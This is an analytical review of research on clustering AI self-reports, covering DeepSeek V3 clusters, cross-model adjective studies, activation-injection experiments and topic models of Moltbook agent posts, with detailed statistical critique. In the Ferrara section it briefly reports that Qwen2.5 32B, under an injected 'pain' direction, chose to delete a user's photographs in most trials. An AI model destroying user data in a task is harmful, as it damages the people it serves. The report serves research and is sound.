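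The predictability was welcome to Bricknell, who would like to screen prompts for danger by predicting which state they will put a model into. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the state belongs to the model or to the conversation, but the distinction is very important for anyone who wants to treat the five clusters as categories of how DeepSeek V3 describes itself. Bricknell acknowledged that the content of the conversations shaped the clusters "considerably", and he did not claim that the five covered all the model's possible states. The sizes of the clusters mean little because he chose the conversations for their length. A collection with fewer erotic conversations would presumably have produced a smaller sensual cluster or none.

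The best evidence that DeepSeek V3 adds something of its own is that Bricknell found no sensual cluster when he ran the same procedure with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. He thought DeepSeek V3's looser guardrails on explicit content might explain this. The input was the same, so the difference must come from the models or from the analysis. But he does not say what Gemini answered after the erotic conversations. It may have declined to play along, or it may have given sensual answers too few or too mild to form a cluster. Reading both models' answers to the same 200 or so conversations would settle this more quickly than another round of clustering.

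### The question as a source of clusters

One commenter on the post argued that the elicitation prompt strongly shaped the answers. It assumes that some part of the model is alive and can be felt, and it asks for raw words or sounds, which leaves little room for an answer such as "I have no feelings". The commenter suggested repeating the study with a very different prompt, such as "Describe your current processing state" or a request for whatever word or image comes to mind, without explanation. If the clusters then disappeared, Bricknell would have mapped how conversations interact with one way of asking about feelings, rather than anything stable inside the model. He welcomed the suggestion.

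The test is easy to run, and because both prompts would follow the same 1,000 conversations, the adjusted Rand index could compare the two groupings. The result would be decisive only if the clusters did not survive. If they did, the conversations could still be the cause, because erotic role-play would probably affect the answer to any question and a Spanish conversation would still get a Spanish answer. To separate the model's account of itself from the mood of the conversation, a researcher could also ask DeepSeek V3 to describe that mood without mentioning itself. If those descriptions fell into the same five groups, the answers about feeling would add nothing to what the model can say about any text it reads.

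Another commenter asked what would happen if ordinary text came before the question. Bricknell replied that he had meant his conversations to be ordinary but was sure they were not representative. The simplest baseline is to ask the question a few hundred times with no preceding conversation. Those answers would show how DeepSeek V3 responds to the prompt alone, and each cluster could then be described by how much it differs from them.

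*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* describes such checks on a related kind of data, texts that several families of models wrote when a prompt gave them almost no direction. It reports that each family's mix of subjects persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, the embedding model or the model that labelled the texts. Those texts are not self-reports, and a preference for mathematics or religious themes may hold up better under such changes than a way of talking about feelings. But the study shows that one project can vary all three choices.

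### Clusters that mark single conversations

Bricknell's conversations differed in subject from the start. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) show that conversations can diverge and stay different even when they all begin the same way. They put three copies of a model in a text-only environment, and the prompt described an infinite space without rules and invited each copy to do whatever it wanted. The copies exchanged messages for up to 1,000 rounds, in three independent runs per model. The researchers made one embedding from every ten rounds of text, using the same OpenAI model as Bricknell.

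The researchers' main finding is that such conversations keep adding new words while their meaning moves less and less, which they call semantic collapse. They tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including more random word choice, distinct personas, mixed groups of models and removing memory, but none reliably restored the variety of meaning. In one attempt, they trained a model to be more diverse, but it began to repeat nonsense tokens that differed from run to run, and the measured distance between the runs went up. A large distance between embeddings can therefore come from texts with no content.

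Kong and colleagues also clustered the embeddings, separately for each of five models, and did so more carefully than Bricknell. They used a variant of k-means on the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings, so UMAP could not create gaps between clusters. They tried 30 random starting points for each number of clusters from two to ten. They kept the solutions with the best silhouette scores, rejected any with very small clusters, checked with the adjusted Rand index that different starting points gave similar groupings, and chose the smallest number of clusters that remained. But trying different starting points on the same texts is a weak test of stability. Their comparison between independent runs was a stronger test, although there were only three runs per model.

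In that comparison, the clusters mostly corresponded to the runs. The adjusted mutual information between clusters and runs ranged from 0.202 to 1.000, depending on the model. Like the adjusted Rand index, this measure is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, so for at least one model the clusters were exactly the three runs. The match between clusters and the early or late phase of a conversation was close to chance, from −0.006 to 0.138. A conversation typically entered a cluster and stayed there for a long stretch, and the runs shared no common sequence of stages. Exceptions included two clusters from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, one about clarifying tasks and one about feedback and learning, which both appeared in all three runs.

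These lasting differences could arise without different subjects. The copies received random names and identifiers in each run, and the team found that runs could diverge even when the models chose their words without randomness. The early messages presumably set a direction that the copies followed as they responded to their own earlier text. The clusters were also close together, with an average cosine distance of 0.162 between their centres (a similarity of about 0.84), so a stable boundary between two clusters does not necessarily mark a large difference in meaning.

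The team's own check leaves it unclear whether distances of that size mean much. Two language models that could not see the embeddings rated how similar 200 pairs of excerpts were in meaning. Their ratings followed the embedding distances closely, with rank correlations of −0.861 and −0.717 (negative because similar texts have a small distance). But the team drew the pairs from all five models, and about four out of five possible pairs join texts from two different models. The result is therefore good evidence that the embeddings capture large differences, but weaker evidence that they capture the small ones between clusters within one model.

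The texts in this study are ordinary messages, not self-reports, but the result matters for anyone who collects self-reports during long conversations. A researcher who asked a model how it felt 1,000 times over three conversations could find three well-separated, highly stable clusters that only reflect which conversation each answer came from. Resampling the answers would not reveal this, because every sample would contain all three conversations, so the researcher would need to collect new ones. Bricknell avoided the problem by taking one answer from each of 1,000 conversations. A weaker form of it could still occur if many of those conversations were similar, for example because users had pasted in the same role-play script.

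His word "attractor" needs different evidence, because one answer at the end of a conversation cannot show that the model was moving towards a state or would return to it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) followed whole conversations in which seven models debated 20 controversial topics in pairs. They adjusted the embeddings for the topic so that it would not dominate the comparison. They found that when a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations moved towards stable regions that depended on the model and not on the topic. To test DeepSeek V3 in a comparable way, one could ask about its state at several points in a conversation, change the subject abruptly, and check whether later answers return to the earlier cluster.

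## Five adjectives from seven models: do different systems describe themselves alike?

Ko and Geiping found that long conversations settle into regions that depend on the model. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) argued instead that after one particular prompt, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe themselves in much the same words and may be settling into a shared state.

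The researchers prompted each model to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state and keep feeding its output back into its input, describing this as a "self-referential feedback loop". In their first experiment, they then asked about "direct subjective experience" and used a language model to judge whether each answer reported one. Depending on the model, 66% to 100% of the answers did. After three control prompts, six of the seven models reported an experience in at most 2% of trials. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which did so in 100% of trials when asked the question without any preparation. But the sample answers for that condition mostly hedge (in one, the model begins by saying it "cannot identify a clear subjective experience"), so the judge may have counted some expressions of doubt as reports.

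That experiment measured only how often models claim an experience. The third experiment was about the content of their self-reports, so it is the one that matters for grouping them by meaning.

### The design

The researchers asked each model to describe "any current state" in exactly five English adjectives, one per line, without commentary. They planned 20 sets of adjectives per model in each of four conditions. In the self-referential condition, the request followed the loop prompt. In the history condition, it followed an instruction to write about the Roman empire, with each output building on the last, and in the conceptual condition, an instruction to generate ideas about consciousness. The zero-shot condition had no preceding task.

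They embedded every set with the OpenAI model that Bricknell used and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of sets within each condition. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the design and the pair counts.

| Condition | Average similarity | Pairs | Sets that give this many pairs | Sets planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 0.657 | 9,591 | 139 | 140 |
| History | 0.628 | 8,646 | 132 | 140 |
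| Conceptual | 0.587 | 10,731 | 147 | 140 |
| Zero-shot | 0.603 | 12,720 | 160 | 140 |

Fixing the format at five adjectives was a good idea because it removes differences in length and layout, which would otherwise dominate any comparison between models. But it also removes most of the stance, meaning whether a report affirms, denies or leaves open the state it mentions. "Present, recursive, attentive" could come from a model that claims to feel something or from one that is describing its instructions. Only an unusual adjective such as "non-conscious", which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in the conceptual condition, expresses a denial.

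### The argument for a shared state

Berg and colleagues expect the three model families to diverge when a prompt is vague and unlike anything in training, because the families had different training data, architectures and fine-tuning. If they converge instead, that might point to a shared attractor in their internal representations.

They also use the convergence as evidence against roleplay. If the models were only telling a story that suited the context, each family's story should differ because its training differs. Two results from the other experiments support this argument. The conceptual prompt raised the subject of consciousness without producing claims of experience, so merely mentioning the subject is not enough. The team also tested Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features with roughly readable meanings, and picked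 features related to deception and roleplay. When they suppressed these features, 96% of answers after the loop prompt affirmed being conscious, compared with 16% when they amplified them. If the model had been playing a role, the effect should have been the reverse.

The steering result is the more interesting of the two, but it cannot explain why GPT-4o and Gemini chose similar adjectives. It came from Llama, which was not one of the seven models that supplied adjectives, and Llama was asked directly about being conscious.

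The argument from convergence has a gap, which the paper partly concedes. Its limitations section allows that a model might draw on human writing about inner life without representing this as a performance. Such a model would not need to use its roleplay features. Several such models would also sound alike if they had been trained on similar text, and the loop prompt closely resembles a meditation instruction. One of the paper's alternative wordings is called "Meditative Focus". Convergence is therefore evidence against roleplay only if the model families would have roleplayed differently, and nobody has shown that they would.

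### Pairs are not observations

The pair counts do not fit the design. Seven models with 20 sets each give 140 sets, and 140 sets give 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs, but none of the four conditions has that number. The appendix repeats the counts and states that each trial produced a single embedding, but it does not explain the difference. Failed or badly formatted answers could account for the conditions with 139 and 132 sets, but not for those with 147 and 160. An eighth model would give 160 sets, and a 21st set from each model would give 147, but the paper mentions neither. If the extra sets came mostly from one model, that model has more weight in the control averages than in the self-referential one.

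A larger problem is that the t-tests on the pairs, which gave p-values as small as 10⁻³⁰⁰, assume that every pair is an independent observation. Each of the 139 self-referential sets appears in 138 pairs, so one odd set from Gemini would lower 138 similarities at once.

How much this matters depends on r, the correlation between two pairs that share a set. If pairs without a common set are independent, the standard error of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

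√(1 + 2(n − 2)r)

where n is the number of sets. With n = 139 and r = 0.1, the factor is √28.4, or about 5.3. The t-value for the comparison with history then falls from 15.8 to about 3. With r = 0.25, it falls to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while the comparisons with the other two controls stay above 4. Berg and colleagues do not report r, so the true values are unknown. Even this correction is generous, because it treats 20 answers from one model as 20 independent reporters.

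The gaps are also modest. The reported t-values imply that individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The gap between the self-referential and history conditions is 0.029, roughly a quarter of that.

The claim is about agreement across models, but 1,330 of the 9,730 planned pairs (14%) compare a model with itself. These same-model pairs probably don't explain the gaps between conditions. To produce the gap with the history condition on their own, they would have to be about 0.21 more similar after the loop prompt than after the history prompt. For the conceptual condition the figure is about 0.5, which is hardly possible. Same-model pairs might even reduce the measured difference from the control, because a model without an induction prompt often falls back on a stock description, and this repetition raises the control average. Reporting the average over cross-model pairs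 alone would settle the question and needs no new data.

### A permutation test

A permutation test is a standard way to test similarities that share items. *GRASP* (2023), which measured how much groups of human raters agree, had the same difficulty because each rating depends on both the rater and the item. It shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times, recalculated its measure after each shuffle, and counted how often the shuffled value exceeded the real one. This procedure doesn't require the pairs to be independent.

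For the adjectives, a permutation test can compare the self-referential condition with history. The test statistic would be the difference between the two conditions in average similarity over cross-model pairs. Each shuffle would randomly split each model's 40 sets into two groups of 20, regardless of condition, and recompute the difference. Whole sets move between groups, so all the pairs that share a set move together. If 12 of 10,000 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13 / 10,001, or about 0.0013.

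The comparison needs adjusting because the two conditions differ in subject ("historical" against "recursive"), and the shuffled groups would mix them, which could distort the result. The analyst can subtract each condition's average embedding before shuffling and then compare squared distances instead of cosines. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the real gap stays the same apart from a factor of two.

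A stricter version swaps all of a model's answers together, so that all of GPT-4o's self-referential sets trade labels with its history sets. Seven models allow 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/128, or about 0.008. This is far larger than 10⁻³⁰⁰, but it is about as much evidence as seven models can provide about models in general. I would guess that the gaps with the conceptual and zero-shot conditions survive this test and that the gap with history is doubtful.

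### Where the adjectives come from

The statistics can show at most that the self-referential sets are more alike, but the wording of the prompts may explain why. Before describing their state, models in the self-referential condition read a loop prompt that told them to remain disciplined and focus on the present state. The appendix gives one representative set per model and condition, or 35 adjectives per condition. In the self-referential condition, 14 of the 35 repeat a word from the loop prompt: "present" (six models), "disciplined", "focused", "self-referential" and "looping". Ten more are close paraphrases of it, namely "recursive", "attentive" and "concentrated".

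In the history condition, 17 of the 35 adjectives also repeat the prompt, including "informative" from six models and "historical" from four. In the conceptual condition only "non-conscious" does, and the zero-shot condition had no induction prompt to copy from. The two conditions whose prompts contained reusable words, history and self-referential, also have the highest average similarity. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since the history samples contain more borrowed words than the self-referential ones but are less similar on average. Seven samples per condition are too few to tell how much of the similarity has another cause.

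The controls also seem to vary less than the argument requires. In the zero-shot samples, all seven models chose "analytical" and six chose "responsive", so they agreed on single words at least as much as they did under the loop prompt. Models from three companies apparently share a stock description of an AI assistant.

Other work gives reason to doubt that different models generally give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. For each request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. Among metaphors about time, the paper described just two visible clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

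*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this picture. In its re-analysis, the time metaphors form one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones. The earlier work used a threshold of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also exceeded it. The re-analysis attributes much of the measured sameness to "the shared geometry of answering the same prompt" and leaves open whether the hivemind exists.

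Both papers make the adjective study's results harder to interpret. If models often agree on open-ended requests, their agreement after the loop prompt is unremarkable. And if answering the same prompt is enough to make responses more similar, the size of that effect will vary by prompt, which may explain part of the differences between conditions.

As with DeepSeek V3, a better control would not ask the model about itself. After the loop prompt, a researcher could ask for five adjectives describing a person who is following those instructions and see whether the answers were again "present, attentive, recursive". Berg and colleagues could also have collected adjectives using the five wordings of the loop prompt from their first experiment, one of which asks the model to observe observation and never mentions focus. They report that claims of experience persist when the prompt is reworded,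 but not whether the adjectives do.

### Similar across models, unstable within one

A later study, *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (Balani and Panda, 2026), seems to contradict the finding. Balani and Panda asked Gemini twelve questions, 30 times each, each time in a new conversation. Four questions, asked after the loop prompt, were about Gemini's subjective experience. Four were philosophical, such as whether free will exists, and four had a checkable answer, such as a derivative.

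A language model first reduced each answer to a core claim in a fixed format. For the experience and philosophy questions, the claim consisted of a stance (affirms, denies, uncertain or depends) and a brief reason, and for the checkable questions, it consisted of the conclusion and the method. The researchers then embedded the 360 claims rather than the full answers, and defined the instability of a question as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over its 435 pairs of claims.

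| Questions | Lowest instability | Highest instability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience, after the loop prompt | 0.295 | 0.384 | 0.343 |
| Philosophy | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.192 |
| Checkable answer | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.105 |

Balani and Panda handled the pairs better than the adjective study did, by reducing each question's 435 similarities to one number and comparing the twelve numbers, four per group. The self-referential questions differed from the philosophical ones (p = 0.007), but the difference between the philosophical and checkable questions was not significant (p = 0.057). They were wrong to say that no two groups overlap, because a checkable question about factorial code scored 0.187, inside the range of the philosophical questions. Only the self-referential group is separate from the other two.

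An instability of 0.343 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.657, the same figure as for the self-referential adjectives. One paper presents 0.657 as tight clustering and the other as the least stable result in its data. The match is a coincidence, since the texts and embedding models differ, but it shows that a cosine similarity means little without a comparison group.

The two results are compatible because the adjective study mostly compares answers from different models, while Balani and Panda compare repeated answers from one. Suppose that after the loop prompt all seven models draw their five adjectives at random from the same pool of ten. Any two sets then share 2.5 adjectives on average, whether or not they come from the same model. Suppose also that without the prompt each model repeats its own fixed set, and sets from different models share one adjective. Only 14% of pairs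 come from the same model and share all five, so the average over all pairs is about 1.6. In this example, the loop prompt would make the models more similar to each other while making each model's own answers less consistent.

The formats also differ. An answer that affirms a sense of "attention folding back on itself" and one that calls it uncertain would probably lead to similar adjectives, but Balani and Panda's template would record two stances. They don't report how often each stance occurred, which would show whether Gemini wavered between affirming and doubting or gave one stance with changing reasons. They list as a limitation that cosine similarity does not reliably separate a paraphrase from a different stance.

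Part of the instability may also come from the design. In each self-referential trial, Gemini wrote its own response to the loop prompt before answering the question, so the 30 answers followed 30 different texts. The other questions had no such preceding turn. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), which also used the loop prompt, avoided this variation by having each model write one response to the prompt and placing that same response before every question. Comparing Gemini's instability with and without a fixed response would show how much of the 0.343 comes from the question about experience itself.

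### One sentence in the prompt

If the prompt supplies much of the vocabulary, a small change to the prompt should change the reports. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) provides a test with Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. The prompt asks the model to write, in a single answer, 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" The model may invent words for what it finds, and at the end it chooses one final word or none.

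Dadfar wrote a neutral version of the prompt, which allows that something activates or that nothing does, and a deflationary version, which adds the statement "You are statistical pattern-matching with no interiority." In the 34 neutral runs, every final word was phenomenological, meaning it suggested felt experience, such as "wondering", "searching" or "presence". In the 37 deflationary runs, 91% of the final words were mechanical, most often "process". Both versions of the prompt contain "process", so the framing determined whether the models settled on it.

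The "neutral" prompt isn't entirely neutral, because it asks a model to look inside itself a thousand times and coin words for the result. Still, the comparison is clean enough to show that the choice of prompt can determine which categories a researcher finds. With the same models in the same week, a researcher using the neutral version would find a category of contemplative language, while one using the other version would find a category of mechanical language. Pooling the reports would produce two well-separated clusters, one for each prompt.

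Dadfar also found that "shimmer", "pulse", "resonance", "loop" and "fold" appeared in all three model families, and concluded, as in the adjective study, that models with different training data should have produced different words. As a control, Dadfar ran ten sessions requesting observations of a forest at dawn. These ended in words like "moss" and "dew" and contained no introspective vocabulary. The control rules out the numbered format as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the models were examining themselves or using a familiar way of writing about self-examination, because describing a forest involves neither.

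The study tests whether the words track activity inside two open models. In Llama 3.1 70B, runs with more "loop" words had more similar activation sizes from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44 over 50 runs). When the same model wrote about roller coasters or knitting, the correlation was 0.05 over 25 runs. The difference between the two correlations is not significant at these sample sizes (p is about 0.10), and "pull", the prompt's own name for an observation, reached 0.40 on the same measure. The result for Qwen 2.5 32B is stronger. Its use of "mirror" words correlated at 0.62 with slow oscillations in activation size, compared with −0.09 in ordinary descriptions.

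Even if both findings hold up, they would not support the idea that shared words mark a shared state. The word that tracked an internal measure in Llama was different from the words that did so in Qwen, and the measures differed too. Dadfar reports that both models use "loop" and "shimmer". A cluster built on those words would combine reports from two systems in which, on this evidence, the words are tied to different things or to nothing.

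### Identical reports from different states

Conversely, models can give the same report in measurably different states. Ferrara (2026) created such states in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (the lead researcher of the adjective study) had found a direction in the internal activity of open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing as the options.

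Injection changes what a model writes, so a model could infer its state by reading its own odd answer. To control for this, Ferrara also showed each model the altered answer without re-applying the direction. For the two smaller models, 106 of 108 combinations of model version, wording, emotion and dose had no trial in which only the report with the injected state was correct. Qwen2.5 32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials.

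The state was still detectable just before the report, when a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness in the model's activity with at least 98% accuracy. The injection also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under the sadness direction. After training on 80 tasks, the models named the injected emotion correctly on every held-out task.

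In all 17,640 of its reports in the main experiment, the untrained 32B model stated that nothing had changed. Any clustering method would put these reports in a single group, mixing answers given under pain, sadness, fear, random disturbances and no injection.

Ferrara also asked the question while the injection was still running, when a model has its best chance of reporting the injected state. At roughly the dose used in the earlier work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a much higher dose, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports, but under the same injection it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it believed someone else had written. A topic model run on the self-reports alone would find a sizeable pain category, and only the judgements about other texts show that the injection had affected everything Llama wrote.

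These are small models, and the "pain" is an artificial disturbance that may not resemble any state in normal use. Ferrara notes that researchers have described introspective reports in larger models, which this work did not test. The models in the adjective study were commercial systems whose internal activity outsiders cannot read, so no one could run the same check on them. Their agreement on "present" and "recursive" is evidence about how they answer that prompt, but they could have agreed because they shared a state or only because they read the same instructions.

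## Several topic models of one website: what AI agents on Moltbook say about themselves

In all the studies so far, researchers wrote the prompts that drew out the self-reports. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, offers self-descriptions that no researcher asked for. It works like Reddit, but only AI agents may post, comment and vote, and people may only read. By early March it had about 2.85 million registered agents, 1.8 million posts and 12 million comments.

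Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model do tasks on its user's computer, such as reading email. The user chooses the model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Every 30 minutes to four hours, OpenClaw wakes the agent, which reads popular posts on Moltbook and may reply or write a new post. Many posts are about the agent that wrote them. In one that Dube and colleagues reproduce, an agent has been reading theories of consciousness and writes that it cannot tell whether it finds them fascinating or only produces the responses that go with fascination.

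### Four topic models

Four teams have run BERTopic on texts from the site, and their estimates of how much of it concerns the agents' inner lives differ. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. They sorted 106,136 post titles into six themes, the largest of which was reflection on consciousness and identity, with 32,759 posts (30.87%). The others were building code (21.99%), trading and crypto tokens (18.02%), greetings and other social rituals (15.68%), security threats (8.04%) and help for humans (5.40%).

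*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers about twice as many posts and keeps more than 60 separate topics, including one each for consciousness, memory and self-introduction. It groups the 16 most prominent topics into families, with memory and self-introduction under identity, and consciousness under philosophy, next to religion. It does not give each topic's share of the posts, but BERTopic normally numbers topics from largest to smallest. Introductions are topic 1, memory is topic 2 and consciousness is topic 8, so consciousness was probably the smallest of the three.

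For *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, Wieczorek (2026) searched the site for words such as "research" and "theory" and collected 357 posts with 2,526 replies. He was not looking for self-descriptions, but the first BERTopic run put most of this material into one topic, which he labelled "Persistence of AI agents' identity and memory". A second run on that topic alone divided it into 42 smaller ones, the largest about philosophy of mind.

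Dube and colleagues had the largest corpus, with posts and comments from 47,379 agents, and found 793 topics in the posts. They set aside 60 of these as formulaic. Claude Sonnet 4 then sorted the other 733 by whether they were about AI agents themselves, humans, relations between the two, or something else. Those about agents themselves made up 10.4% of the topics but contained 21.3% of the posts.

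| | Li and colleagues | Brach and colleagues | Wieczorek | Dube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 122,438 posts, up to 4 February | 232,497 posts, 27 January to 7 February | 357 posts and 2,526 replies, collected 25–26 February | 361,605 posts, 27 January to 18 February (comments modelled separately) |
| Text used | titles only | posts | posts and replies, long ones split | titles and posts |
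| Filters | English, no one-word titles | over 50 characters | science keywords | English, 100 largest communities |
| Embedding model | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | SciBERT | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| Clustering | k-means, 150 clusters | HDBSCAN | HDBSCAN, run twice | HDBSCAN |
| Minimum cluster size | none | not reported | at most 11 (the smallest topic in the first run) | 50 |
| Outliers | impossible with k-means | moved to the nearest topic, share not reported | left out: 368 in the first run, 867 in the second | 49.9%, all moved to the nearest topic |
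| Merging | by hand, 150 clusters into 6 themes | 16 main topics into 4 families | by hand, 60 topics into 10 groups | by software and a language model |

### Merging and counting

Li and colleagues' figure of 30.87% for the consciousness theme depends on how they merged their clusters. Two of the researchers named each of the 150 clusters from its keywords and some sample titles, then grouped the names into six themes and discussed disagreements until they agreed. An average cluster has about 708 titles, or 0.67% of the total, so the consciousness theme is equivalent to about 46 average clusters. If seven of these had been put in the code theme instead, code would be the largest theme.

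Some clusters could easily have gone under a different theme. The printed codebook lists seven clusters under each theme, or 42 of the 150. Those under consciousness include one about seeking karma (the site's score for upvotes) and one about a manifesto for machines working together. A cluster about curing "amnesia" with better memory files is under code, although Li and colleagues quote a post from that theme that describes memory as "who you are". Another pair of researchers could therefore have made a larger or smaller consciousness theme from the same clusters.

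Using only titles probably adds errors in both directions. Dube and colleagues reproduce a post by an agent whose model had just changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5. The post asks whether the agent is still the same, but its title is "The Same River Twice", which a program that reads only titles is unlikely to connect with AI identity. Li and colleagues say that relying on titles limits the detail of their results and that the software may have put some posts in the wrong topic.

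The corpus that Dube and colleagues collected gives several answers by itself. The third row is calculated from their counts.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Topics about AI agents themselves, among 733 topics | 10.4% |
| Posts in those topics, among 272,620 English posts outside the formulaic topics | 21.3% |
| The same posts, among all 361,605 collected | 16.1% |
| Posts in the subject area "Philosophy & Opinion", among the 272,620 | 10.3% |
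| Posts that one analyst coded as self-expression, in a sample of 300 | 28.0% |

Dube and colleagues interpret the rise from 10.4% to 21.3% as evidence that agents put disproportionate effort into writing about themselves. But the number of topics depends on how finely HDBSCAN divides a subject. If agents write about their own existence in similar words, HDBSCAN will produce a few large topics, and if they write about finance in many different ways, it will produce many small ones. The average topic about agents themselves contains about 760 posts, compared with 370 for all topics. These topics may be larger because their posts resemble each other more, not because agents prefer the subject.

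The 21.3% figure is also hard to trust as a count of posts. Claude gave the same class to 89.8% of topics when the researchers reworded the prompt. But when three of the researchers classified 200 posts themselves, their majority view matched the class assigned to the post in only 35.3% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement (the kappa was 0.09). One reason for the low agreement is that the researchers read the posts, while Claude saw only each topic's name and ten keywords, and every post inherited the class of its topic. The sample deliberately included many rare and difficult posts, so agreement on typical ones may be higher. The researchers also agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.295), so the boundary between a post about oneself and a post about something else is unclear even to people who read the posts.

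The subject areas have a similar weakness. The software assigned each topic to one of seven areas by comparing embeddings of the topic's name with embeddings of a keyword list for each area. As a result, a joke post about an agent's first day, in which it discovers that its soul is in a text file, is under "Governance & Moderation", where a reader looking for self-descriptions under philosophy would miss it.

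### Outliers and oversized topics

HDBSCAN left half of the posts in Dube and colleagues' study outside any cluster, and the software then moved each of them to the nearest topic. If these outliers spread across the topics in the same proportions as the other posts, it would be equally accurate to say that about 10% of posts are about the agents themselves and 50% have no clear topic. But the outliers may have spread differently, for example if many vague posts about being an agent were closest to a topic on identity. Reporting the share of posts about the agents themselves before and after the move would show whether they did.

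The three large studies all present the site as fully divided into subjects, but only Dube and colleagues report how many posts did not fit at first. Wieczorek excluded the outliers, which in his second run made up 867 of 2,752 text segments, nearly a third.

His first run had a different problem. Its biggest topic was labeled as identity and memory because its keywords included "memory" and "consciousness", but the topic was so large that this label described only part of it. When he divided it, philosophy of mind accounted for only 270 of the 2,752 segments. The rest included 106 segments about quantum theory and information, 102 about Chinese poetry and literature, and a small topic on cancer research. The first run alone would have suggested that agents who discuss science mostly discuss themselves.

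Wieczorek attributes the oversized topic to BERTopic's known tendency to produce one large cluster and many small ones. The embedding model, SciBERT, may also have contributed. It is a BERT model trained on scientific papers, without the further training for sentence comparison that Sentence-BERT introduced, so it may place most Moltbook texts close together. The topic contains either 75% or 87% of the material, depending on whether the total is 3,675 segments, the sum of the counts in his table, or 3,167, the total given in his text.

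This study counts replies the same as posts, and 88% of its texts are replies. A post about consciousness that receives 30 replies can contribute 31 texts to that topic, so topic sizes partly measure which posts attracted comments.

Some of the difference between 30.87% and 21.3% may also come from a change in what agents wrote over time. Li and colleagues covered roughly the first week, when many agents were new, while Dube and colleagues covered more than three weeks. Running the pipelines on the same posts would separate the two explanations, and this would be easy because the Moltbook datasets are public.

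Emotion labels vary even more than topic shares. Dube and colleagues found that fear accounted for 40.3% of the posts that their classifier did not label neutral. Li and colleagues describe using the same kind of classifier, a small language model trained on six emotion datasets, but they found fear in only about 9% of non-neutral posts and happiness in 79%. When Dube and colleagues removed formulaic posts and comments, the share of fear fell from 42.6% to 25.3%, and joy became the most common emotion. They warn that the classifier learned from human text and reacts to hedged wording, which language models often use. A category of fearful self-descriptions based on these labels might therefore only reflect cautious phrasing.

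### Human operators

People can't officially post on Moltbook, but a person sets up each agent and can tell it what to post. Li and colleagues quote a new agent saying that its human first asked it to find out how the other agents were doing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which Dube and colleagues cite, found evidence of human influence on 54.8% of the agents and traced 32% of all comments to four accounts. Brach and colleagues cite evidence that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often trigger the posts. It could also mean that many agents run on computers that their users switch off at night.

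None of the four teams separated posts that agents wrote independently from posts that people requested. Li and colleagues treated all activity as coming from autonomous agents, which they list as a limitation. Dube and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't determine who was behind any particular account.

The number of independent writers is also much smaller than the number of posts. According to Dube and colleagues, the most active 1% of agents, fewer than 500 accounts, produced 76% of all posts and comments. Brach and colleagues found single authors who posted about 5,000 times in twelve days. A category's size therefore reflects its share of posts and comments, and a few busy accounts can create a category or double its size. Dube and colleagues' data include an identifier for each agent's owner, so an analyst could count every owner once and see which categories remain.

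The agents' apparent shared interest in human culture is largely one organisation's marketing. Four of the 18 topics in Wieczorek's first run promote FinallyOffline, a website about fashion, music and sport, and he interprets them as agents observing human culture. In Li and colleagues' data, FinallyOffline's two accounts were by far the most active commenters on Moltbook, each with more than 13,000 outgoing links to other agents, while the next account had 3,713.

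### Templates and repeated text

About 16% of the post embeddings in Brach and colleagues' corpus are exact duplicates, because many agents post from templates. Identical texts have a distance of zero, so they form the densest regions in the data, and HDBSCAN will turn any template with enough copies into a topic. Brach and colleagues removed the duplicates before drawing a map of the posts, but they don't mention removing them before fitting the topic model. If they left the duplicates in, and some are standard greetings from new agents, those greetings will have enlarged the self-introduction topic.

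Dube and colleagues dealt with templates by removing whole topics. They classed a topic as formulaic if at least 79% of its texts were near-duplicates. This removed 4.7% of posts and 47.9% of comments. The method can miss templates that are mixed in with original posts, and it can discard original comments that fall in a formulaic topic. The researchers have not compared the result with human judgements.

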